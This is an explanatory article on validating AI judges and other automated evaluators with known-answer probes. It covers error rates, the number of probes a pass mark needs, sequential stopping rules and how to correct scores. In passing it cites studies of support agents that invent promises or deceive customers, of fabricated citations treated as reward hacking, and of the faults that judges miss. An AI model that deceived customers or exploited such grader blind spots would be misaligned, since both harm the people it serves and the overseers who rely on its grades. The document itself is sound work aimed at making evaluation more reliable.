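# Validating automated evaluators with known-answer probes before deployment

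## What a known-answer probe is and what it can reveal

An automated evaluator is a program that grades the output of other AI systems. It may be a script, a set of tests or a language model. It takes in an answer, a piece of code or the record of a task and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. An AI judge is an evaluator that is a language model following written grading instructions. Developers use evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, but evaluators also make mistakes, and testers need to find out how many and what kind before anyone relies on the verdicts. One way is to mix known-answer probes, or probes, into the items the evaluator grades. A probe is an item whose correct verdict the testers settled beforehand, and the key is the record of these correct verdicts.

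Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, and an AI judge checks the answers of the shop's support chatbot against that policy. A tester takes a correct answer, changes "30 days" to "60 days" and gives it to the judge. Under the policy, the edited answer must fail, which makes it a known-bad probe, and the unedited answer must pass, which makes it a known-good probe. If the judge passes the 60-day answer, the tester knows that it misses at least one wrong deadline. If the judge fails it, the tester learns less, because the judge may have compared the deadline with the policy or may simply fail every answer that mentions a refund. The tester needs the judge's verdict on the unedited answer to distinguish between these two possibilities.

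The judge prompt in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) supplies the true policy facts and what the company owes the customer, and asks the judge to quote any statement by the support agent that contradicts them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and planted single faults in correct runs, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. One small language model, told to check every step, flagged 99% of the 300 faulty runs but also all 100 clean ones. A larger model flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones, which suggests it was detecting faults, but it missed most of the invented promises. These ended the agent's reply in 50 of the faulty runs, in one of four wordings. The larger model caught the wording about a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.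 A judge may catch one error and miss another that looks similar to the tester, so testers write several probes for each kind of error, called a probe family.

### Counting the verdicts

Suppose the tester gives the refund judge 100 probes, half of them known-bad, and counts the verdicts.

| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-bad probes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Known-good probes | 5 | 45 | 50 |

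The detection rate is the share of bad items that the evaluator rejects, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it rejects, here 5 of 50, or 10%. Papers use other names for these rates, and sometimes the same name for different things. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "sensitivity" for the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, while Mohammadi uses it for the share of faults that a judge flags.

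The refund judge gave the right verdict on 90 of the 100 probes, so its accuracy is 90%. A lenient evaluator that catches only 40 of the 50 bad probes but never fails a good one also scores 90%. So does a harsh one that catches all 50 but wrongly fails 10 good ones. The difference between these kinds of error matters when the evaluators are used on real answers, which are seldom split evenly between good and bad. The next table assumes a base rate (the share of real answers that are bad) of 5%, or 50 in 1,000. It also assumes that each evaluator catches bad answers and wrongly fails good ones at the same rates as on the probes. For comparison, the table includes an evaluator that passes everything.

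| Evaluator | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on the probes | Accuracy on 1,000 real answers | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund judge | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 5 | 95 |
| Lenient | 80% | 0% | 90% | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Harsh | 100% | 20% | 90% | 81% | 0 | 190 |
| Always "pass" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% | 50 | 0 |

The evaluator that never reads anything scores five points higher than the refund judge on the real answers. The probes reveal the problem immediately because half of them are answers known to be bad.

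*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether citations written by language models were real. Naboulsi set a pass mark that the judge had to reach before it went into use, which was 90% agreement with hand-checked labels. The judge reached 96% on 50 citations. But 88% of those citations were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%, and a margin of four citations is too small to rule out luck. A second check, on 150 citations with a larger share of fabrications, did separate the two, with the judge scoring 72% and the constant answer 55%. The judge caught 78% of the fabrications.

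A high agreement rate can also conceal leniency. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on checking feedback on students' programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a program that approved everything would agree with the human labels about 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would agree about 91% of the time. The judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a similar agreement rate with human raters, 88.3%, but was too strict. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which gives a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 15%.

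Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose averaging the detection rate and the share of good items passed, which gives a figure that does not depend on the base rate. They compare two judges on 1,000 labelled items, 8.3% of them safety violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and judge B catches 57% with a rate of 8%. B has the higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). An evaluator that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Balanced accuracy corrects for bad items being rare, but the refund judge, the lenient evaluator and the harsh one all score 90% on it, so telling them apart requires looking at the two rates separately.

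Which rate matters more depends on who has to deal with the verdicts. At a 5% base rate, the refund judge fails 140 answers, and only 45 of them are bad. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes a much worse case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company's evaluators raised 4,002 flags on a set of test cases, and 24 of them pointed to real failures.

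### Where the known answers come from

The refund probe has a known answer because the tester inserted the error. A change that alters the correct verdict is a damaging edit, and one that leaves it the same, such as a reordered sentence, is a neutral edit. The tester can also change the policy instead of the answer, so that a correct "30 days" becomes wrong under a new 14-day rule. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes such a procedure, in which a language model picks one value that the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. Five checks then remove the cases where the rewrite did not work cleanly. Constructing known answers takes little effort, and it produced exact labels for all 400 of Mohammadi's runs without any annotators.

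An edit may not do what the tester intended. If the shop gives members 60 days and the customer is a member, the planted error is not an error. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check edits to scientific claims. A majority confirmed 246 of the 288 damaging edits, which were meant to make claims overreach their evidence. Only 96 of the 190 neutral edits were usable, mostly because the annotators could not agree on whether padding and elaboration had preserved the meaning. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", had clearly changed it. Testers still need both kinds of edit, because neutral edits alone cannot expose a judge that never changes its verdict, and damaging edits alone cannot expose one that changes its verdict after any edit.

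Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. When Mohammadi let a language model run the refund desk, 13 of its 60 runs went visibly wrong, all by stopping too early. A judge that had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops caught 6 of these 13. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read as if the case had been resolved, which none of the planted early stops did.

Other answers are known by proof or rule. A 15% restocking fee on an $80 order leaves a refund of $68, and code that crashes on a permitted input must be marked as failing. These answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, but the rule can be incomplete. Competitive-programming sites accept a program when it passes their official tests, which can miss bugs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, re-tested 20,375 programs accepted by the site AtCoder and found bugs in at least 906, so an answer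 key that treated every accepted program as correct would be wrong for more than 4% of them. Formal specifications, which state in machine-checkable form what a program must do, are stricter but can also contain errors. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified software, includes an audit mechanism because even carefully curated specifications can contradict one another, conflict with the reference program or be impossible for any program to satisfy.

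Where neither an edit nor a rule determines the correct verdict, as with tone or the completeness of legal advice, qualified people judge the items, and the verdict they agree on goes into the key. An expert-labelled sample consists of real items from the evaluator's intended work, graded in this way, so it avoids the artificiality of planted errors. But labelling takes a lot of work. Jain and colleagues estimate 200 hours to label the feedback of five models. The approach also assumes that each item has one correct verdict, so the key can mislead where experts reasonably disagree. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that the judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by their alternative.

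Answer keys from two sources can show different faults in the same evaluator. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two AI judges decided whether edited texts were acceptable. Planted errors, such as reversed opinions and garbled sentences, got past both judges at most 10% of the time. Human labels on a different set of edits showed that the judges rejected 84% of the bad edits but also half of the good ones.

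### Three uses of probes

Developers can use probes to decide whether to put an evaluator into use. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, accepts a grading script only if it passes the reference solution, fails deliberately flawed submissions, and passes the alternatives where a task has several valid solutions. The task authors write down the expected verdicts before the script runs, and a second person reviews them without relying on the script's output, so that the script's verdicts don't influence the answer key.

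Known-good probes catch many of the faults in scripts written by AI systems, which tend to reject correct solutions. The generated scripts in *Veritas* (2026) accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on one benchmark. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) discarded every generated test suite that rejected a program known to be correct. This reduced the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from 58–92%, depending on the model that wrote the tests, to 5% or less. Between 5% and 39% of the suites remained. For the weakest model, though, 43% of the remaining suites were vacuous, a defect that known-good probes cannot expose.

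Estimating an evaluator's error rates is a separate use with stricter requirements for the probes. Lee and colleagues estimate both rates from human-labelled items and use them to correct the evaluator's scores. For this use, the bad items must be about as hard to spot as those in real work. Blatant errors suit an admission test, where missing even one is disqualifying, but they inflate the estimated detection rate. MagicSchool's evaluators now catch all 570 of its invented cases of unmistakable failure, but Rohlfs and colleagues present this as a check on severe cases, not as an estimate of how many real failures the evaluators find. The number of probes also limits how precise the estimate can be, since no false alarms in 100 clean runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

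After an evaluator is admitted, the same probes can be used to detect changes in it. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, and the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time establishing that the chatbots had not got worse. Naboulsi's judge, which looked citations up on the web, flagged 37% of them as fabricated in the first part of a long run and 49% in the next, although the mix of material had barely changed. Even a small edit to the instructions can shift the results. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), giving a judge mostly examples with the verdict "yes" raised the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points while the answers stayed the same. Rerunning a fixed set of probes after every such change shows whether the evaluator's judgments have shifted.

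An evaluator whose results on fixed probes stay steady may still be wrong about new material. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, points out that a frozen set of labelled items can detect only changes in the judge, not errors that arise because the system being graded has changed. In Li's data on coding agents, for example, the judges accepted a larger share of failed repairs when the agent was more capable. A team that replaces its chatbot therefore needs labelled answers from the new one, even if the judge still passes all its old probes.

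No single kind of evidence can settle how far to trust known-answer probes. Statistical theory shows how strong a conclusion a given number of correct verdicts supports, but only if the probes resemble the real items, which theory cannot establish. Examination boards and crowdsourcing platforms have long used planted items to check human graders during routine work. Experiments with planted errors measure detection exactly, but only for the errors that somebody thought to plant. Audits against expert labels cover real errors, but their answer key is less certain. Reports on evaluators in use reveal failures that nobody planned for, and tests of repairs help show whether an evaluator that fails its probes is worth keeping.

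## How many probes a pass mark needs

The refund judge caught 45 of its 50 known-bad probes, but it might have caught 42 or 48 of a different 50, and a pass mark has to allow for this variation. The standard model assumes that an evaluator with a 90% detection rate catches each bad item with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and the tester can calculate how many probes are needed to support a claim about the detection rate.

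### A perfect score

An evaluator with a detection rate of p catches all n known-bad probes with probability p^n. For a rate of 80% and 10 probes, that is 11%, so a tester who sees 10 catches out of 10 cannot rule out an evaluator that misses one bad item in five. To find out what a perfect score does rule out, the tester looks for the rate at which it would have a probability of only 5%. Solving p^n = 0.05 gives

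p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate. It is 74% for 10 probes and 94% for 50. If a tester reports this bound after every perfect score, it will exceed the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The first column of numbers in the table comes from solving the same equation for n, and the other two come from a similar calculation that allows for misses.

| Detection rate of at least | Probes, no misses | Probes, one miss | Probes, two misses |
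|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A handy approximation is that n catches without a miss put the miss rate below about 3/n.

Blood centres use the same arithmetic. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on filtering white cells out of donated blood, *Pre-Storage Leukocyte Reduction of Whole Blood and Blood Components Intended for Transfusion* (2012), calls for 95% confidence that more than 95% of the filtered units meet the standard. A centre can show this by testing 60 units with no failures, 94 with one or 124 with two.

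The table also works for known-good probes, with false alarms in place of misses. An evaluator that passes all 59 of 59 good probes probably has a false-alarm rate below 5%. But if 5% of answers are bad, an evaluator with a 5% false-alarm rate would fail about 48 good answers in every 1,000, nearly as many as the 50 bad answers it is meant to catch. When bad answers are rare, the table's 99% row may therefore be necessary for known-good probes even if it isn't for known-bad ones.

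### Scores with misses

For other results, testers can use the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the evaluator catches k of n probes, the lower bound is the detection rate that would give a 5% chance of k or more catches. This is 95% for 59 catches out of 59, as before, and 92% for 58 out of 59. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end instead. For the refund judge's 45 out of 50, it runs from 78% to 97%. The 3.6% limit on the false-alarm rate after 100 clean runs also comes from the two-sided interval. The one-sided limit would be 3.0%.

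Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, compare a worker who gets 1 task wrong out of 3 with one who gets 10 wrong out of 30. The best estimate of the error rate is one third for both, but the exact interval runs from 1% to 91% for the worker with 3 tasks and from 17% to 53% for the worker with 30. An employer who fires both on that estimate may be firing a good worker who got one task wrong by chance.

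How narrow the interval must be depends on the claim. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), a study of AI judges deciding whether entries in two databases describe the same thing, puts the uncertainty at about 10 percentage points either way for 100 items. That was enough for the study's comparison between rates of 53% and 99%, but a pass mark often has to separate 95% from 99%, which requires a narrower interval.

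*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, has a third verdict for cases where the evidence does not settle whether an agent meets the threshold. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is otherwise "inconclusive". With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its trials is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and passes after 200.

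### The cost to good evaluators

The zero-miss rule protects the tester from bad evaluators, but it also rejects many good ones. An evaluator with a true detection rate of 99% catches all 59 probes only 55% of the time, and one with a rate of 98% does so 30% of the time. Errors in the key have the same effect. If 1% of the key's verdicts are wrong, a flawless evaluator also has only a 55% chance of a perfect score, so the tester should re-examine any probe that an evaluator misses. The FDA guidance similarly allows a centre to replace a failed unit if an investigation traces the failure to the donor's blood and not to the filtering.

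Allowing some misses, with more probes to compensate, helps good evaluators pass. Under each plan below, an evaluator with a 95% detection rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Probes | Misses allowed | Chance that a 98% evaluator passes | Chance that a 99% evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% |

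To choose a plan, the tester names two detection rates, one too low to accept and one that should normally pass, and sets a tolerable risk of error for each. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, gives two equations that link these choices to the number of items and the number of allowed failures. Manufacturers call the chance of rejecting good work the producer's risk and the chance of accepting bad work the consumer's risk. The equations have no direct solution, but a short program can solve them by trial. For each number of allowed misses, starting from zero, it finds the fewest probes that keep the consumer's risk at or below 5%, and it stops when the producer's risk is also low enough. If a 99% evaluator should pass at least 90% of the time, the plan needs 153 probes with three misses allowed. If a 98% evaluator should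 pass that often, the plan needs about 310 probes with nine misses allowed. The plans need this many probes mostly because the two detection rates are close together.

A plan chosen without this calculation can be much more lenient than it looks. NIST's worked example allows three failures in 52 items. Used as a pass mark, it would accept a 99% evaluator almost every time, but also a 95% evaluator 74% of the time and a 90% evaluator 22% of the time.

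### Stopping early

A tester can often reach a verdict before using all the probes. The FDA guidance describes a two-stage plan in which a centre tests 60 units and accepts the process if none fail. If exactly one fails, the centre tests 71 more and accepts only if none of those fail. A process with a 5% failure rate has a 4.6% chance of passing at the first stage and a 0.4% chance of passing at the second, for a total of the permitted 5%. For an evaluator with 99% detection, the second stage raises the probability of passing from 55% to 71%.

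Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, can stop after any probe. After each one, the tester divides the probability of getting the verdicts so far from a 95% evaluator by the probability of getting them from a 99% one. A miss is five times as likely from the 95% evaluator, so each miss multiplies the ratio by 5. Each catch multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With a 5% risk of accepting the 95% evaluator and a 10% risk of rejecting the 99% one, the tester accepts when the ratio falls to 1/18 and rejects when it reaches 9.5. An evaluator that misses nothing passes after 71 probes, and one that misses a single probe passes after 111. An evaluator that misses two of the first 25 probes fails.

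On average, this test takes about 100 probes for an evaluator that is right 99% of the time and about 60 for one that is right 95% of the time, compared with 153 for the fixed plan. Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, sets out the test for the same two failure rates, 1% and 5%, and *AgentAssay* applies it to AI agents. An AI judge's verdicts cost little, so the main benefit of using fewer probes is that the tester can keep the unused ones for a later test.

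Testers must fix the stopping rule before the test begins. Suppose a tester plans on 59 probes with no misses, sees a miss, extends the test to 93 probes with one miss allowed, and after a second miss extends it to 124 with two allowed. Used alone, each plan passes a 95% evaluator at most 5% of the time, but a tester who accepts a pass at any of the three points passes it 9% of the time. The FDA guidance also forbids stopping early, so a centre that planned to test 94 units cannot stop at 60 even if none have failed.

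Testers who want to look at the results whenever they like can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary confidence interval has no such guarantee when the data determine the stopping point. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build a confidence sequence by betting repeatedly against every possible value of the rate. If a value is true, the stake bet against it has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the tester can discard any value whose stake has grown that much.

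*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough, rather than when it clears a pass mark. In nine trial evaluations, each with about 200 items run 10 times, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It samples more cautiously when the measured success rate is below 1%, because a rare success can be important. In a test of an evaluator, the rare event is a miss, so a tester who wanted this protection would have to record misses as successes. The items must also come in random order, since a string of easy items at the start could end the test too soon.

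### Probes that resemble each other

All these numbers are valid only if each probe gives independent evidence. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of an international standard, states the same assumption. When one fault in an item has a cause that is likely to produce others, it recommends counting the item once, as faulty or not, however many faults it has. Probes made from one template raise the same problem. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four wordings, so the 50 verdicts amounted to little more than four separate results.

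Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If each template produces m probes, and the verdicts on probes from the same template have a correlation of ρ, then n probes give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose a tester makes 60 probes from six templates and the evaluator catches them all.

| Correlation within a template | Independent probes they are worth | Lower bound on the detection rate |
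|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 83% |
| 1 | 6 | 61% |

The tester can't tell from a perfect score which row applies, because the correlation shows only in whether misses cluster, and a perfect score has no misses. The tester has to assume a value for the correlation or write more templates. Running the same 59 probes ten times does not help. As Pilditch points out, repeated responses belong to a single item and items belong to larger groups, so the repeats show how consistent the evaluator is on those 59 probes but little about how it would do on other probes.

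An evaluator can also pass on its total score despite missing every probe in one family. This can happen if a tester spreads 153 probes evenly over 51 families and allows three misses. Claims about individual families therefore need separate counts. MagicSchool's evaluators, for instance, each had between 12 and 79 planted cases, so a perfect score supports a lower bound of 78% for the smallest set and 96% for the largest.

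Testing each family separately takes more probes and makes a good evaluator even more likely to fail under the zero-miss rule. Six families with 59 probes each require 354 in total, and an evaluator with 99% detection in every family gets through all of them without a miss only 3% of the time. The tester could instead settle for showing 90% detection in each family, using 61 probes per family and allowing two misses in each. That takes 366 probes, and the same evaluator passes all six tests 87% of the time. This seems the better plan for most purposes, with a stricter pass mark for any family where a single miss would do serious harm.

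### Repeated tries

An evaluator with 95% detection has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 probes out of 59. If a developer tests five such evaluators and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^5, or about 22%. With ten evaluators, it is 39%. Evaluators built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which usually lowers this chance. For five evaluators, it cannot exceed 24% however their errors are related. To keep it to at most 5%, the developer can require each of the five to catch 90 probes out of 90.

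*AgentAssay* uses a less strict correction, due to Holm, when it runs many tests at once. It ranks the m results by strength of evidence and holds the strongest to a risk of 5% divided by m, the next to 5% divided by m − 1, and so on. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) addresses the harder case where testers compare many models and also look at the results repeatedly. Its method limits the chance of even one false claim across all the comparisons at every look.

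The chance that a passing evaluator is good also depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose that one candidate in ten has a 99% detection rate and the other nine have 95%. About 5.5% of all candidates will be good and pass the 59-probe test, and about 4.4% will be weaker and still pass, so 44% of the evaluators that pass are weaker ones. The 95% confidence describes how often the test makes a mistake about a given evaluator, not the probability that an evaluator that passed is good.

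Revising one evaluator and retesting it on the same probes also gives it several tries, and can be worse than testing five at random. Suppose the refund judge misses three of 59 probes, all about deadlines, and its developer adds a line about deadlines to the instructions. If the judge then catches all 59, the developer knows that the line works on those three probes, but the judge may still miss other wrong deadlines as often as before. The formula for a perfect score no longer applies, because the developer used the probes to revise the evaluator. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for tests that remain valid whenever they stop, explicitly assumes that the model is fixed before the test items are drawn.

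The remedy is to keep two sets of probes, one that the developer can use as often as necessary while revising the evaluator and another saved for a single final test. If the evaluator fails that test and the developer revises it again, the next test needs new probes and counts as another try. Crowdsourcing platforms face a similar problem. Joglekar and colleagues note that the platforms have to change their known-answer tasks often because workers share the answers.

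### A square-root rule for crowd workers

One well-known figure for how many known-answer items to use is much smaller than 59. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker answers L questions. Some are control questions with known answers, which show how far the worker tends to guess too high or too low, and the rest are real questions. Each extra control question improves the correction for the worker's bias but leaves one fewer answer to a real question.

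In the two-stage method, the requester first estimates each worker's bias from the control questions, then subtracts it from the worker's other answers and averages the results across workers. Liu and colleagues show that with k control questions per worker the expected squared error is

(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of a worker's random errors and r is the number of workers who answer each real question. Since r is proportional to L − k, the best k is the one that minimizes (1 + 1/k)/(L − k), which is roughly the square root of L. For L = 100 the exact answer is 9. The choice isn't delicate, because anything from 5 to 15 control questions raises the error by less than 4%, but a single control question raises it by about 65%, and so does using 50. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the method has to estimate that too, and the best number for L = 100 rises to about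 15.

The joint method estimates the workers' biases and the true answers together, so each worker's agreement with the others on the real questions also counts as evidence. It needs only about L control questions divided by the square root of the number of real questions, where L is the number of answers per worker. With 100 answers per worker, that is 5 control questions for 400 real questions and 1 for 10,000. At least one is necessary because comparing the workers with each other cannot reveal that they all guess too low.

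This reduction in control questions depends on having the right model of the workers. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers but analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed almost half of all the questions to be control questions and still did worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method's best number of control questions stayed close to the prediction. They also tested the rules on 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 household items and on 386 people's forecasts for 245 American football games. The predictions matched the football data well. For the prices, which all the students tended to underestimate, the best number of control questions was higher than predicted, but using the predicted number reduced accuracy only slightly.

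The proofs cover numerical estimates but not pass/fail verdicts. In their reply to the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu and colleagues report that the two-stage rule for a standard model of discrete answers is also a constant times the square root of L. One reviewer objected that the paper assumes all workers answer the same number of questions, while on real platforms most workers do only a few tasks. Liu and colleagues replied that they made the assumption mainly for simplicity and that the results should extend to unequal workloads.

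The rule suits crowd workers because their answers are scarce and the requester wants a good combined estimate, not a guarantee about any one worker. Nine correct answers out of nine would show only that a worker is right at least 72% of the time. An AI judge, by contrast, can grade thousands of extra probes cheaply without leaving real items ungraded, but somebody has to establish the correct verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) starts from this imbalance, with a small set of items labeled by both experts and the judge and a much larger set labeled only by the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings a study needs to reach a chosen statistical power, and recommends collecting more of them for the types of item where the judge's ratings predict the human ones poorly.

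For an AI judge, then, the number of probes should depend on the claim being made and hardly at all on how many items the judge grades. The square-root rule would require 9 probes for a judge that grades 100 items and 1,000 for one that grades a million. The FDA guidance includes a table for routine checks on batches of different sizes, with the same 95% standard and no failures allowed. It requires 45 units from a batch of 100, 57 from a batch of 1,000, and 59 from a batch of 20 million.

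### Whether the probes resemble real work

A bound on the detection rate applies only to the kind of items from which the tester drew the probes. The FDA guidance warns that a conclusion from its table holds only for the batch that supplied the sample. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to evaluating applications built on language models, therefore recommends checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample and fixing the acceptable level of agreement beforehand. Planted errors are rarely a random sample of real ones, and a tester who selects probes by difficulty, as examination boards do, deliberately makes them less representative.

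The formulas do not account for this kind of mismatch. In Mohammadi's test, the exact 95% interval for the judge's detection rate was 76% to 95% on the 50 planted early stops and 19% to 75% on the 13 natural ones. More planted stops of the same kind would have narrowed the first interval without bringing it closer to the second.

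## Correcting scores with the error rates that probes measure

An evaluator that misses its pass mark can still be useful if its developers only need an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are bad. They can measure how often the evaluator errs in each direction and adjust the figure accordingly. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, usually with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978.

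### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Let D be the detection rate, A the false-alarm rate, f the true share of bad answers and r the share that the evaluator fails. The evaluator fails a share D of the bad answers and a share A of the good ones, so

r = D × f + A × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (r − A) / (D − A)

If an evaluator with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% fails 40% of the real answers, the true share of bad answers is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1), or 50%. This can be checked with 1,000 answers, 500 of them bad. The evaluator fails 350 of the bad ones and 50 of the good ones, for a total of 400, or 40%. The raw failure rate is ten percentage points too low here, but it can also be too high. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were bad, the evaluator would fail 70 of them and 90 good ones, or 16% in all. For this evaluator, the raw rate is correct only when 25% of the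 answers are bad, because missed bad answers and false alarms are then equal in number.

The formula cannot estimate f when D equals A, because the evaluator then fails good and bad answers equally often and its total does not depend on f. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality gate for a food-ordering agent that failed none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. For this gate, r, D and A are all zero, so the formula becomes 0/0.

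The correction can also give impossible results. If r is below A, the estimate is negative, and if r is above D, it exceeds 100%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if the separate study had found no false positives, and −1% if it had found two.

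### Totals and single verdicts

A corrected total does not show which verdicts are wrong. Suppose an evaluator has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one real item in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 items, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly fails 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are right. The general formula for this share, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is

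D × f / (D × f + A × (1 − f))

The correction brings the estimated failure rate from 1.094% back to 0.1%, but somebody still has to read the 1,094 flagged items to find the 95 bad ones. That may be acceptable, since it is much less work than reading all 100,000, and the evaluator passed only 5 bad items. A developer who wants to act on the flags without reading them needs a much lower false-alarm rate. For half of the flags to be right, that rate would have to be about 0.095%, and showing that it is no higher would take about 3,200 known-good probes with no false alarms.

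When bad items are this rare, even the corrected total is sensitive to small errors in the measured false-alarm rate. If the probes had measured a rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected share of bad items would have been negative.

### How many labelled items the correction needs

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval for the corrected score. They count correct answers instead of bad ones, so their specificity, q0, is D, and their sensitivity, q1, is 1 − A. Their raw score, p̂, is 1 − r, and the true accuracy they estimate, θ, is 1 − f. In the terms used here, the standard error of f is

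√[ r(1 − r)/n + f² × D(1 − D)/b + (1 − f)² × A(1 − A)/g ] / (D − A)

where n is the number of real answers that the evaluator judges, b the number of known-bad probes and g the number of known-good ones. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one right and one wrong verdict to each set of probes, with a similar adjustment for the real answers. In their simulations it contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval drawn around the raw score almost never did.

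The first term under the root shrinks as the evaluator judges more real answers, but the other two depend only on the probes. With 100 probes of each kind, the interval for the 50% estimate runs from 41% to 59%, no matter how many real answers the evaluator judges. Narrowing the interval to less than 10 points takes about 650 probes in total.

Lee and colleagues give a much lower figure, about 200 labelled items, for an evaluator with the same error rates. But in their example the evaluator fails 70% of the answers, which at a 70% detection rate means every answer is bad, and the interval is shorter than usual because it cannot extend above 100%. Even then, their formula gives a width of 13 points for 100 items of each kind and 9.6 points for 200 of each, so their figure of 200 seems to fit 200 of each kind better than 200 in total.

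The best division between known-bad and known-good probes depends on what the evaluator finds in the real answers. For fairly accurate evaluators, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

b/g ≈ r/(1 − r) × √((1 − D)/A)

They suggest starting with about 10 probes of each kind to estimate D and A roughly, then using this rule to split the rest. If the evaluator in the example failed 20% of the real answers instead of 40%, the rule would call for 60 known-bad and 140 known-good probes out of 200, which narrows the interval by about a tenth compared with an even split. Known-good probes matter more as failures become rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the failures the evaluator reports.

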